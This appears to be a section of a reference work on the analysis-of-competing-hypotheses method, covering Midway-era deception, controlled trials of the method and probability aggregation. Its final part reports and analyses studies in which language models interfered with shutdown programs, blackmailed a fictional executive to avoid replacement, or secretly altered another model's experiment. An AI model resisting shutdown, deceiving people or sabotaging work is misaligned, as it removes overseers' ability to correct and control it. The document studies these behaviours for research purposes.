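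Stech and Elsässer regard ACH-CD as one part of a longer process. Before analysts can rate a piece of evidence, they must notice that something is odd and consider whether the cause is deception or an ordinary error.

They turn to Barton Whaley, whose study of surprise attacks Heuer had used, and his co-author J. Busby for a way to notice oddities. Whaley and Busby's "congruity theory" starts from the idea that an imitation never matches the real thing in every respect. Analysts should therefore choose collection methods that are likely to expose a mismatch. A Japanese pilot, for example, could have seen that the *Tangier* and the *Salt Lake City* were not carriers, even though they could sound like them. But genuine things can also seem incongruous to people who do not know them well. Nosenko, who was probably a real defector, gave a muddled account of his career that was full of incongruities.

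The physicist R. V. Jones, who worked on scientific intelligence for the British Air Staff during the Second World War, had a way of checking such oddities. In *Some Lessons in Intelligence*, a 1993 talk at the CIA, he compared an intelligence service to a brain that learns about the world through sight, sound, smell and touch. A deceiver must block or falsify all these channels, preferably with a consistent story. The target should open as many channels as it can, because the deceiver may overlook one, and examine each more closely, because a false signal may be cruder than a real one.

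Stech and Elsässer add a statistical version of this from Jones's other work. Analysts should compare both the average and the spread of suspicious readings with normal data, since faked readings may have the right average but vary too little. At Midway, Japanese analysts might have checked whether the carriers they heard in the Coral Sea were in radio contact with as many aircraft as real carriers would be. American codebreakers had found that the Japanese could follow carriers in and out of Pearl Harbor by listening to radio traffic between the carriers and their aircraft.

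Jones also recommended experiments that force an adversary to reveal more. The Americans carried out the best-known example in May 1942. Japanese messages referred to the target of the coming attack as "AF". Codebreakers in the Pacific were confident that this meant Midway, but some officials in Washington thought it might be Samoa, Hawaii or the American west coast.

Parker's *Revisiting the Dispute over the Identification of "AF" as Midway* gives an account from Donald Showers, then a junior officer in the codebreaking unit in Hawaii. Showers was sitting at the next desk when Joseph Rochefort, who led the unit, asked Jasper Holmes how to confirm the meaning of AF. Holmes knew about Midway's water supply from his time at the University of Hawaii. He also knew that an undersea cable connected Midway to Oahu. He suggested using the cable, which the Japanese couldn't hear, to tell the island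 to report by radio, in plain English, that its water-making equipment had broken down. Another codebreaker, Joseph Finnegan, predicted that the Japanese on Wake Island would pick up the message and report it to Tokyo.

On 22 May, codebreakers in Melbourne published a decrypted Japanese report that the air unit at AF had only enough water for two weeks. Parker had written in his earlier history that there was no direct evidence for the episode, because he could not find the order in Nimitz's files. Showers read the history and wrote to him.

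The experiment was powerful because the Americans chose evidence that would be very unlikely unless AF was Midway. If AF were Samoa, Japanese intelligence would have had no reason to report that AF was short of water. The Japanese also did not know they were being tested. If they had known the Americans were reading their messages, they could have sent a false report about AF.

Stech and Elsässer suggest that Japan could have tested the American radio deception with a realistic feint towards New Guinea or Australia in late May. If no carriers came to meet it, the Japanese might have realised that the carriers had left. The feint would have been less decisive than the water message, because carriers that were there might have held back. It would also have used ships and fuel that Yamamoto wanted for Midway. The cancelled flight over Pearl Harbor might not have settled the question either.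 The last American carrier left on 30 May, and after that an empty harbour would have been consistent with both an ambush at Midway and carriers in the Coral Sea.

### Suspicion on the American side

The Americans also had to consider whether they were being deceived. In mid-May Nimitz wrote that he had a fairly good idea of Japanese intentions "unless the enemy is using radio deception on a grand scale". A few days later he noted that communications intelligence was his only source. The warning signs that Heuer and Pherson later listed would have applied to him, because he depended on a single kind of evidence, that evidence had arrived at a critical time, and he was about to commit most of his fleet because of it.

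Nimitz looked for reasons to doubt the evidence without rejecting it. General Delos Emmons, the army commander in Hawaii, thought the Japanese might attack Oahu instead. Nimitz assigned Captain James Steele to review all the intelligence and argue the opposing case at every opportunity. Steele never found enough to change Nimitz's mind, and the water message resolved the doubts about AF.

The Allies faced a similar question in December 1943, when the American chiefs of staff suspected that Germany had invented the threat of the V-1 flying bomb to distract Britain from preparing the Normandy landings. They offered to help only if someone they chose could inspect the British evidence. Jones resented this, but the mathematician they sent, H. P. Robertson, was convinced that the threat was real within an hour of seeing the files.

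Rear Admiral Robert Theobald commanded the American naval force defending Alaska. Nimitz sent him the composition, timetable and plan of the Japanese force heading for the Aleutians, but Theobald treated the information as Japanese deception and left it out of his plans. When more detail arrived in late May, he feared a ruse to draw him westward and stationed his main force 400 miles south of Kodiak. On 3 June, the day the codebreakers had predicted, Japanese carrier aircraft attacked Dutch Harbor in the Aleutians.

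## Controlled experiments on analysis of competing hypotheses

Stech and Elsässer already knew the outcome of the Battle of Midway when they chose their ratings. An experiment can avoid this problem by giving two groups the same evidence, having only one use ACH, and comparing their answers. Few researchers ran such experiments before agencies adopted the method. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) pointed out that official American guidance from 2009 cited no evidence for its claim that ACH "has proved to be a highly effective technique" for large amounts of data.

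One early experiment, published in January 2000 by Robert Folker, an Air Force master sergeant, compared ACH with less formal approaches. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reported that ACH had shown a significant advantage. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, described the result as mixed, because ACH had helped intelligence analysts find the correct answer to one problem but not to another. With only two problems, it is hard to know whether ACH would help on a third.

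### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek evidence that supports what one already believes, or to give such evidence too much weight. Cheikes, Brown and two colleagues tested whether ACH reduces this bias. The experiment later appeared in a journal as Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008).

The researchers recruited 24 employees of a research corporation, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, and asked them to explain a 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS *Iowa*. The three possible explanations were that a sailor had rammed the bags of powder in too hard, that friction had caused a spark, and that a crew member had planted a device. Investigators have never conclusively established the cause, so the researchers could measure bias but not accuracy.

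Participants read 60 items of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the three explanations after each round. The first two rounds favoured ramming and sabotage, and the researchers judged that the last two made friction the best explanation. Twelve people filled in an ACH matrix as they read, while the other twelve read without one and rated the evidence only at the end.

If people are biased, those who believe an explanation after one round should rate the next round's evidence as more favourable to it. Cheikes and colleagues measured this link with a correlation, which is 0 if there is no link and 1 if the link is perfect. It was 0.36 without ACH and 0.28 with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Among people who had never been analysts, the correlation was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Among people who had been analysts, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30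 with it, a difference that could also be due to chance. ACH may therefore help beginners, but that finding comes from seven people who used it and five who did not. On average, both groups still favoured ramming at the end.

The matrix also affected how participants read meaning into items that the researchers considered neutral. The group without ACH made 78 such errors, 61 of which treated the item as support for an explanation. The group using ACH made 101, but these were much more evenly balanced, with 53 treating the item as support.

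Later trials found less benefit from ACH. Martha Whitesmith, who completed a doctorate on intelligence at King's College London in 2018, tested it on an intelligence scenario. According to *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence.

In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 191 law students a case with a main suspect and let each student choose six of 24 questions to have answered. One group had learned about ACH and the other had received general information about biases. The researchers expected the second group to look for evidence of guilt, but both groups preferred questions that might clear the suspect and rated the exonerating evidence as more important. The groups' ratings of the suspect's guilt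 did not differ either. Because neither group showed a bias toward guilt, the trial provides little evidence about whether ACH can correct one. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix.

Confirmation bias may also be less common among analysts than Heuer assumed. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) gave 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets problems whose answers showed how they had weighed the evidence. Two-thirds balanced the evidence for and against each hypothesis, and only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone. However, all of them saw the evidence in an ACH-style matrix with the ratings already filled in, and they might have done worse starting from raw reports.

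In the same paper, Dhami and her co-authors tested the layout of the matrix on 161 staff and students at a British university. When hypotheses were in columns, as in ACH, 62% of people chose the answer that indicated reliance on supporting evidence. Of those who read the same information as text, 67% chose that answer, compared with 39% of those whose matrix had hypotheses in rows. The researchers suggest that people can follow the evidence on one hypothesis more easily when they read across the page. If others can repeat this result, putting hypotheses in rows may help more than the rule for counting minuses.

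### A captive from one of four tribes

The trial by Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami is the most informative because its problem had a correct answer. They recruited 50 British intelligence analysts from a training course, who had on average 14 months' experience. They randomly assigned 25 to use ACH after a half-day session with the organisation's own trainers. The other 25 worked however they liked and received the training afterwards.

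The analysts read about a man captured at random in an imaginary region with four tribes. The Acanda and Conda were hostile, and the Bango and Dengo were friendly. The analysts learned each tribe's share of the population, what percentage of its members had each of twelve features, and which features the captive had. For example, 90% of the Acanda practised a religion and the captive did not, so only 10% of the Acanda matched him on this feature. The table restates the feature figures as the percentage of each tribe that matched the captive.

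| The captive | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is under 40 | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| uses social media | 75% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| speaks Zebin | 50% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| is employed | 25% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| does not practise a religion | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| is not from a large family | 75% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| was not educated to age 16 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
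| does not have high social status | 25% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| speaks Zimban | 75% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| has no political affiliation | 25% | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| wears traditional clothing | 75% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| does not have fair skin | 75% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| **Tribe's share of the population** | 5% | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| **Correct probability** | 8% | 15% | 46% | 31% |

The correct probability for each tribe is proportional to the product of the twelve percentages in its column and its share of the population. In a region of ten million people, about 4.6 Acanda, 8.2 Bango, 25.6 Conda and 17.1 Dengo would have all twelve features. The Conda make up 46% of these people. This calculation assumes that the features are independent within each tribe. The problem did not state this, but the researchers saw no sign that any analyst had assumed otherwise.

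On the twelve features alone, the captive would most likely be Acanda (36%), followed by Conda (33%). But the Acanda are only 5% of the population, and taking that into account makes them the least likely tribe. ACH has no step for using base rates, so even an analyst who read the evidence perfectly could pick the wrong tribe.

Heuer's count does not solve the problem either. Suppose an analyst enters a minus wherever fewer than half of a tribe's members share the feature. The Acanda, Bango and Conda then tie for first place with five minuses each, and the Dengo, the second most likely tribe, come last with seven. Giving a double minus to any figure of 10% or less adds two to every total, so the ranking stays the same.

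### Where the ACH users went wrong

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, studied the same 50 analysts' written work. Nine of the 25 ACH users (36%) and eight of the 24 others who gave an answer (33%) correctly chose the Conda. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

Only three ACH users took account of the tribes' sizes, compared with 13 in the other group. Twenty ACH users gave at least two tribes the same rank, as expected from the count above, compared with only three of the 16 people in the other group who ranked all four tribes.

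ACH users also had trouble applying the method. Just one of the 25 rated the evidence by a consistent standard. Five followed Heuer's rule of counting only the evidence against each hypothesis, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. Using both was probably sensible, since it threw away less information, but it means most of them were not using ACH as Heuer designed it. Nine of the 25 reached a final conclusion that did not match their own matrix.

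Some parts of the training worked. Fifteen ACH users checked how much their conclusion depended on their assumptions, compared with only one person in the other group. ACH users were also much better at judging which features were useful for telling the tribes apart. The correlation between their ratings and a mathematical measure of usefulness was 0.68, against 0.17 in the other group. But ACH users who were good at this were no more accurate about the tribes than those who were bad at it, because the method is a poor way of combining the evidence once the best of it has been identified.

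Mandel and colleagues also asked analysts for the probability of each tribe separately. The four answers should add up to 100%, but on average they added up to 154% in the group without ACH and 177% in the group with it. When they asked only whether the captive was hostile or friendly, the two answers added up to nearly 100% in both groups, so the analysts did not simply misunderstand percentages. People tend to find more support for a possibility when someone names it separately, and rating every named possibility against twelve features may have strengthened this effect.

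The average answer was 26 percentage points from the correct probability with ACH and 21 points without it. A randomly chosen analyst without ACH would have been more accurate than a randomly chosen analyst with it about 62% of the time. But a difference of this size would arise fairly often by chance, so the trial does not establish that ACH made people less accurate. With only 25 people in each group, the trial had roughly a 40% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference in either direction.

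### Informants of uncertain reliability

Real analysts rarely receive exact percentages from a source they fully trust, so Karvetski and Mandel used vaguer evidence in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*. Their 227 participants were Canadian graduates recruited online, not analysts. Each judged six cases in which a graffiti suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. The evidence was a background check and statements from two informants, graded with NATO's codes for sources.

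In one case, the background check says that the suspect is "likely" to be a street artist. An informant whose reliability nobody can judge agrees, but a completely reliable informant says that he is a gang member. Before seeing any cases, participants stated what probability they attached to each term. A participant might take "likely" to mean 75%, and expect the first informant to be right 55% of the time and the second 95% of the time. The odds that the suspect is a street artist start at 3 to 1. Multiplying them by 55/45 for the first informant and 5/95 for the second gives odds of about 0.19 to 1, so the probability that he is a gang member is 84%.

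Karvetski and Mandel did this calculation for every participant, using the participant's own figures. This let them check whether people's conclusions followed from their premises, even though there was no correct answer about the suspect. The conclusions were off by about 31 points on average, and ACH made no detectable difference. In the case just described, participants' figures implied an average 71% chance that the suspect was a gang member, but their answers, scaled to add up to 100%, gave only 58%.

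The six cases formed three mirror-image pairs, in which the same evidence pointed the opposite way. A consistent person would give mirror-image answers. Participants' answers departed from this by 22 points with ACH and 18 points without it, a small difference at the edge of statistical significance. The trial was large enough that it would very probably have detected a medium-sized benefit from ACH.

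ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. In their matrices, an informant who was as likely to be wrong as right counted about 30% as much as one who was certain to be right. At that rate, three worthless informants could nearly cancel out a perfect one. Karvetski and Mandel did not collect similar ratings from the other group, so they could not say whether ACH caused this error or merely failed to prevent it.

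They also summarised an experiment they had run with Daniel Irwin. People playing the part of analysts estimated the probabilities of three hypotheses before and after using ACH. Their estimates were less coherent afterwards, and the group's average was less accurate. Most treated two perfectly correlated clues as independent, and this error became more common when the researchers made the duplication more obvious.

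### The 2024 review

A critical review published in 2024 covered six experiments reported in seven articles, two of which were about the same 50 British analysts. It concluded that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve judgment and may even do harm, although some parts of it might help. It advised intelligence organisations not to require analysts to train in ACH or use it. One of the review's two authors had helped to run several of the experiments.

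The first half of the verdict is well supported, because the trials used different tasks and different kinds of people, and none found a clear improvement in accuracy or coherence. It also corrects a 2017 review by Coulthart, which had called ACH effective, with a "highly credible evidence base". Mandel and colleagues rejected that conclusion because the existing studies were small and their results mixed.

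The evidence that ACH does harm is weaker. Most of the differences unfavourable to ACH were small or could have been due to chance. The clearest ones concern whether analysts' probabilities add up, and checking this is not part of Heuer's method. Nobody appears to have published a new randomised trial of ACH in 2025 or 2026 that would settle the question.

### Making probabilities add up, then averaging them

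Mandel and colleagues got better results by adjusting analysts' answers afterwards, without changing how the analysts worked. The first adjustment, coherentization, replaces a person's probabilities with the nearest set that obeys the rules of probability. When four probabilities should add up to 100%, this usually means subtracting an equal share of any excess from each. The second adjustment averages the resulting figures across several people.

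Suppose two analysts judge the captive's tribe. The first analyst's probabilities add up to 160%, so each falls by 15 points. The second analyst's add up to 140%, so each falls by 10.

| | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo | Total | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst | 20% | 40% | 70% | 30% | 160% | 15.5 points |
| First analyst, adjusted | 5% | 25% | 55% | 15% | 100% | 9.5 points |
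| Second analyst | 30% | 20% | 40% | 50% | 140% | 13 points |
| Second analyst, adjusted | 20% | 10% | 30% | 40% | 100% | 10.5 points |
| Average of the adjusted figures | 12.5% | 17.5% | 42.5% | 27.5% | 100% | 3.5 points |
| Correct probability | 8% | 15% | 46% | 31% | 100% | |

The adjustment removes the general inflation. Averaging then helps because the two analysts made different mistakes. For example, the first analyst's estimate for the Dengo was too low and the second's was too high, so their errors partly cancel.

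In the trial, coherentization cut the average error of the 50 analysts from 23 points to 15, a reduction of 35%. Averaging all 50 sets of adjusted figures brought it down to 9 points, a total reduction of 61%. Groups of three achieved most of the gain from averaging, so an agency would not need 50 people for each question. Coherentization also removed nearly all the difference between the two groups, because the ACH users' extra error had come mainly from their inflated totals.

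These figures make the analysts look better than they were. Someone who knew nothing and gave each tribe 25% would have been off by only about 13 points, and the typical analyst did slightly worse than that even after coherentization. Much of the improvement came from pulling extreme answers towards the middle, which the researchers found also worked on random numbers. But the analysts did know something, and averaging their answers revealed it. The average of all 50 was more accurate than giving each tribe 25%, and larger groups ranked the tribes more accurately, which did not happen with random numbers.

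The trial also used only one problem, with one set of correct probabilities. Stastny and Lehner studied real intelligence questions and found that forecasts from a classified American prediction market, which combines many analysts' estimates, were substantially more accurate than conventional forecasts. Mandel thought it was too soon to conclude this. Averaging takes little enough effort to be worth trying, but the size of the gain outside the laboratory is uncertain.

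### The defenders' replies

Defenders of ACH can point out that half a day is very little training. The British analysts' mistakes support this objection, since people who rate evidence inconsistently and ignore the counting rule aren't testing the method fairly. Across both groups, four of the five people who rated the evidence consistently chose the right tribe, compared with nine of the 29 who rated it inconsistently. Five people are too few to show that practice would have helped.

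But this was the organisation's normal training, so the trial was a fair test of ACH as analysts learn it. Better training also would not remove the three-way tie that the count produces on this problem. Even with practice, people may not follow the steps. Dhami and colleagues cite a study in which army intelligence officers resisted using ACH after training and repeated instructions. British Defence Intelligence taught a version in which analysts score how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up the scores, which is not Heuer's rule. Short training can work when the method is sound. In an earlier experiment by Mandel, analysts gave the probabilities of two alternatives and then chose between them. Only 53% consistently chose the one they had rated more likely, but 83% did after brief training in Bayesian reasoning.

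Another reply is that the tasks were artificial. The researchers answer that a method that fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to succeed on a messy one. This is only partly convincing, because Heuer wanted ACH to stop analysts from overlooking explanations and losing track of evidence, and a tidy problem may not present either difficulty. In the tribe problem, the researchers listed all the hypotheses and evidence in advance. Everyone in the group without ACH identified all four tribes, and sixteen of them drew a matrix unprompted. The trial therefore shows that ACH is a poor way of combining evidence, but it could not show whether ACH would have led analysts to consider, for example, a concealed Indian nuclear test.

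Heuer also recommended ACH for groups, but most of the trials tested individuals. In *The CACHE study*, Convertino, Billman and colleagues (2008) tested nine teams of three students who shared an ACH matrix online. Bias was stronger in teams whose members started with similar views than in mixed teams. Because every team used ACH, the study shows the value of mixing people with different views but not whether the matrix helped. Defenders of ACH are right that nobody has properly tested their claim that it helps groups, but that is also a reason for them not to rely on the claim.

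A commenter on the annotation website Hypothesis agrees that the experiments show no overall benefit, but suggests that Heuer's work may already have reduced confirmation bias across the intelligence community. If so, analysts who had never studied ACH might still have learned its lessons, and a trial would underestimate its value. This could explain the results for the British analysts, but is less likely to explain those for the Canadian graduates, who had no obvious reason to know Heuer's work and did not benefit from ACH either.

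Gustafson argues that structured techniques are worth using for their audit trail even if they improve accuracy only modestly, and that the discipline they impose reduces the risk of catastrophic misjudgment. Accuracy scores do not measure the value of an audit trail, but the trials give some reason to doubt it. A matrix is a poor guide to an analyst's reasoning if the conclusion does not follow from it, as happened with nine of the 25 ACH users, though a reviewer with the matrix could at least have noticed the mismatch and asked about it. Gustafson's claim about catastrophic misjudgment is about accuracy in the cases where it matters most, and no trial supports it. In a pilot study, Artner and colleagues interviewed American analysts and examined their agencies' reports, but reached no definite conclusion about the techniques' value.

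An office that wants a record of its analysis could keep the matrix but stop ranking hypotheses by the number of items of evidence inconsistent with them. Instead, it could have several analysts independently estimate the probability of each hypothesis, adjust each analyst's estimates to sum to 100%, and average the results. Nobody has tested this combination, but each part of it has more support than Heuer's elimination rule.

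### No trial included a deceiver

None of the trials is known to have included an adversary who planted or shaped the evidence. In the tribe problem, the researchers ruled out deception by telling the analysts that the captive had taken a truth serum. In the graffiti cases, informants could be wrong, but participants knew how reliable each one was supposed to be and that the informants had not communicated with each other. The *Iowa* evidence contained conflicting expert testimony about a real explosion, not a false story made up to mislead investigators. The published summaries of Folker's, Whitesmith's and Maegherman's experiments mention no planted evidence.

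The claim that ACH detects deception therefore has no experimental support. It rests on users' accounts, such as Bruce's story of the staged fire at Rabta, and on reconstructions such as that of Midway. The trials do not refute the claim, because analysts who include deception among their hypotheses might notice things they would otherwise miss. But a deceiver could exploit several of the errors seen in the trials. ACH users tended to count duplicated evidence twice, so an adversary who controls two channels could benefit from sending the same lie through both. Worthless sources still changed users' ratings. Users also tended to ignore base rates, which matter a great deal when deception is rare.

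Averaging analysts' estimates would not protect an agency from deception either. Averaging cancels errors that differ between analysts, but a successful deception biases them all in the same direction. If ten analysts read the same planted reports and each gives a 90% probability to an attack in the north, their average is also 90%. Coherentization would not help, because each analyst's probabilities may add up to 100% even though they have all overlooked the possibility of a feint.

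In a 1989 experiment by Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner, army analysts estimated where an enemy would attack and then received equal amounts of evidence for and against their first choice. They generally became more confident in it, and sometimes dismissed the contrary evidence as deliberate deception. A fair trial of a method for detecting deception would therefore need to include honest cases as well as deceptive ones, and to score false alarms as well as missed deceptions. If researchers counted only the lies caught, a method that made analysts suspect everything would get a perfect score.

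## Why language models resisted shutdown: competing explanations tested

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, found that some language models interfered with a program that was about to shut them down. Researchers disagreed about the cause, and tested their explanations by putting the same model in the same situation hundreds of times and changing what it had been told. Intelligence analysts can seldom run such tests.

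### What Palisade found

Palisade gave each model simple maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that the computer running the model would shut down. According to *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown program in 79 of the first 100 runs.

Palisade then told the models to "allow yourself to be shut down". Three OpenAI models still interfered in some runs. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied with this instruction. Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never interfered, with or without it. When Palisade added "even if you have not completed the task", OpenAI's codex-mini interfered in 47% of runs.

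*The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that a later, much larger Palisade study ran more than 100,000 trials of 13 models, some of which interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of runs despite an instruction to allow it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 interfered in 88% to 95% of runs without an instruction to allow shutdown. With that instruction in the user's message, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still interfered in 67% of runs when told to allow the shutdown even at the expense of its task, but in only 2% when told that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

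In Palisade's first experiments, models also interfered with shutdown more often when the instruction came from the developer than when it came from the user, although OpenAI trains its models to prioritize developers' instructions over users'. Palisade could not explain this.

### Five explanations

Palisade's critics and commenters proposed various causes, which fall into five groups:

- **H1, survival:** The model tends to keep itself running, whatever its task.
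- **H2, task priority:** Training has rewarded finishing tasks so heavily that the model puts this above even a clear instruction to allow shutdown.
- **H3, ambiguity:** The model would obey a clear instruction, but it has two that conflict and cannot tell which comes first.
- **H4, role-play:** The model imitates stories in which an AI fights being switched off.
- **H5, test recognition:** The model takes the situation for a test or puzzle and does what it thinks the tester wants.

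The models' own explanations are weak evidence. When Palisade asked them what they had done, they often said they had needed to finish the task. But one claimed it had followed an instruction to override the shutdown, when it had been told to do the opposite.

Palisade did not favour the survival explanation. One of its researchers told a commenter that it was only one hypothesis, and mostly not a good one. One result still seemed to support it, because every model Palisade tested interfered substantially more often when warned that after the shutdown "you will never run again". But Palisade thought the models had probably inferred that such an unlikely story was fiction.

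A commenter suspected that the models behaved as if a hidden grader would score them, as in training. He rewrote the prompt to say that, once a shutdown was imminent, they would earn points by allowing it. With this prompt, adding the "never run again" warning made no appreciable difference, which suggests that the models put the current task ahead of their survival.

### Clarifying the instruction

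Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda rebuilt the experiment in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of five conditions:

| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems; nothing about allowing shutdown | 7% |
| Allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown comes before everything else, and here is how to do it | 100% |
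| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it and its machine will be wiped | 100% |
| Shut down after submitting the answers | 100% |

They also ran o3 and o4-mini 500 times each under the last three conditions, and both always complied. They concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour in this experiment, though their results did not rule out a mild preference for survival.

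Google DeepMind counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to save work first, so the 7% does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. The third prompt also gave both clearer priorities and better directions for complying. In some earlier runs Gemini had done nothing, apparently because it thought this was how to accept the shutdown. Part of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from the better directions rather than the clearer priorities.

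BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a small replication, found the same pattern. o4-mini interfered with shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's prompt and in none of 100 runs with prompts modelled on Google DeepMind's.

Palisade answered that clearer instructions reduce resistance but often do not end it. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* also quotes Palisade's argument that models in real use will often face conflicting instructions. The best support for the first point is Grok 4, which disobeyed a fairly clear instruction two times out of three. Thorstad replies that the problem lies largely with that one model out of 13, in a single task where resisting did no serious harm. That is a good reason not to infer that most models would resist in a catastrophe, but it does not explain why Grok 4 disobeyed.

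### The evidence in a matrix

None of these researchers used ACH. The following matrix and its ratings are this reference's own, based on the 2025 results. The signs mean the same as in the earlier matrices.

| Evidence | H1: survival | H2: task priority | H3: ambiguity | H4: role-play | H5: test recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1. o3 interferes in 79 of 100 runs with no instruction to allow shutdown | + | + | + | + | + |
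| E2. codex-mini interferes in 47% of runs when told to allow shutdown even with the task unfinished | + | + | − | + | + |
| E3. The "never run again" warning increases interference | + | − | − | + | + |
| E4. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini always comply when shutdown clearly has priority | − | − | + | ? | + |
| E5. They still comply when told that they will be replaced | −− | + | + | − | + |
| E6. They comply when the shutdown comes after the task | − | + | + | − | + |
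| E7. Gemini's reasoning often asks whether the shutdown message is part of the challenge | ? | ? | ? | ? | + |

E1 is the result that attracted attention, but it has no diagnostic value because all five explanations predict it. E5 is the best test of a survival drive because it increases what the model stands to lose without changing the priority of the instructions.

If the double minus counts as two, survival has four minuses, the next three explanations have two each, and test recognition (H5) has none. H5 therefore ranks first under Heuer's rule, but its lack of minuses is weak support. A model that recognises a test might get round the shutdown to solve a puzzle, or accept it to pass a safety check, so H5 fits both interference and compliance. The deception hypothesis scored well in the Iraqi matrix for the same reason.

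ACH also assumes that the hypotheses are rivals, but several of these causes could operate in the same model. A threat to the model's existence increased interference under Palisade's instructions (E3) but made no difference under Google DeepMind's clearer ones (E5). A weak preference for survival that a clear order overrides would explain both results, and so would role-play that stops when the instructions don't allow for it. The matrix gives each of these explanations a minus for E5, even if that cause contributed to the result in E3.

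Different models may also need different explanations. Ambiguous instructions do not explain Grok 4's resistance well, since it usually interfered even when told to put shutdown before its task. The o3 model most likely put its task first when its instructions did not say which took priority.

### "Lessons from a Chimp"

In 2025, Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published a broader criticism of research on scheming, comparing the research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. When a chimpanzee named Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and people took this as evidence that she could form new phrases. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim's signs.

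Summerfield and colleagues think scheming research has similar faults: it relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes models in terms that imply beliefs and desires. One of their examples is the widely repeated story that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him by claiming to be blind. But a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser for the model.

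They also discuss shutdown, where a model's goal of solving problems conflicts with its goal of letting itself be turned off. They compare this to a model that has to recommend one dessert after learning that another is better, and nobody would consider that model a threat to humanity if it wavered between the two.

A matrix would expose some of these faults. An analyst who had to fill in a column for conflicting instructions would see that o3's 79 runs fit that explanation as well as they fit a survival drive. A matrix also helps with loaded language, because the analyst has to list "the model altered the shutdown program" as evidence and "the model tried to save itself" as an explanation. But it cannot show how often a behavior occurs from an anecdote, or supply a missing control. If nobody has measured how often models waver over desserts, an analyst can only guess how to rate the shutdown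 result.

The criticism fits Palisade's first announcement, the one Summerfield and colleagues cite, better than its later work. By July 2025 Palisade had run more than a hundred experiments with different prompts, models and settings, and had published its transcripts and code.

### Why some researchers find the demonstrations informative

Aengus Lynch and Evan Hubinger worked on an Anthropic study in which models blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid replacement. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Lynch agrees that the researchers closed off other options until the harmful one looked best, but points out that the model could always have accepted being replaced. Hubinger says Anthropic made it very clear that the result came from stress-testing, not normal use.

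In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) defend such cases as early warnings that show developers what to measure and prevent. In one of their simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment on another model and secretly altered it in 11 of 20 runs. They caution that the rates are not a fair ranking of models, because they searched for scenarios that produced bad behaviour, partly by adjusting the scenarios to particular models. A case found this way can prove that a behaviour is possible, but it is weak evidence of how common the behaviour is.

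A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued instead that even if models have no survival drive, almost any task gives them a reason to avoid shutdown, because a model that is off cannot finish it. The commenter added that a clear instruction may stop this behaviour in one experiment, but developers cannot anticipate every harmful step that would help with a task. A co-author of the post replied that he would worry much less if models reliably obeyed limits written in plain language. He feared a model with long-term goals that nobody had given it.

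The two sides largely agree about what happened in the experiment but disagree about whether written limits will hold as models become more capable. *The Law of Stop* takes the pessimistic view that even a firm instruction is only one more consideration for the model to weigh.

### Changing one fact at a time

Intelligence officers usually have to wait for diagnostic evidence. The CIA could not restart Nosenko's case in Geneva with a different story to see whether he would still contradict himself. R. V. Jones recommended experiments on adversaries, but an adversary may notice an experiment, and an analyst can seldom repeat it many times. Researchers can rerun a language model from the same starting point as many times as their budget allows.

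Suppose a survival drive made a model resist in 1% of runs despite Google DeepMind's clear instructions. If the runs were independent, the chance of seeing no resistance in 1,000 of them would be 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Without such a drive, that outcome would be almost certain. Seeing no resistance in 1,000 runs is therefore overwhelming evidence against a drive of that strength in that situation, though not against a weaker one that clear instructions override.

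*Why Did My Model Do That?*, a 2026 investigation of models' motives, calls careful changes to the prompt or setting by far the most effective way to check an explanation, but warns that a change may alter more than the researcher intended. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (2026) adds that conflicting instructions and accidental hints can produce behaviour that looks like evidence of a motive.

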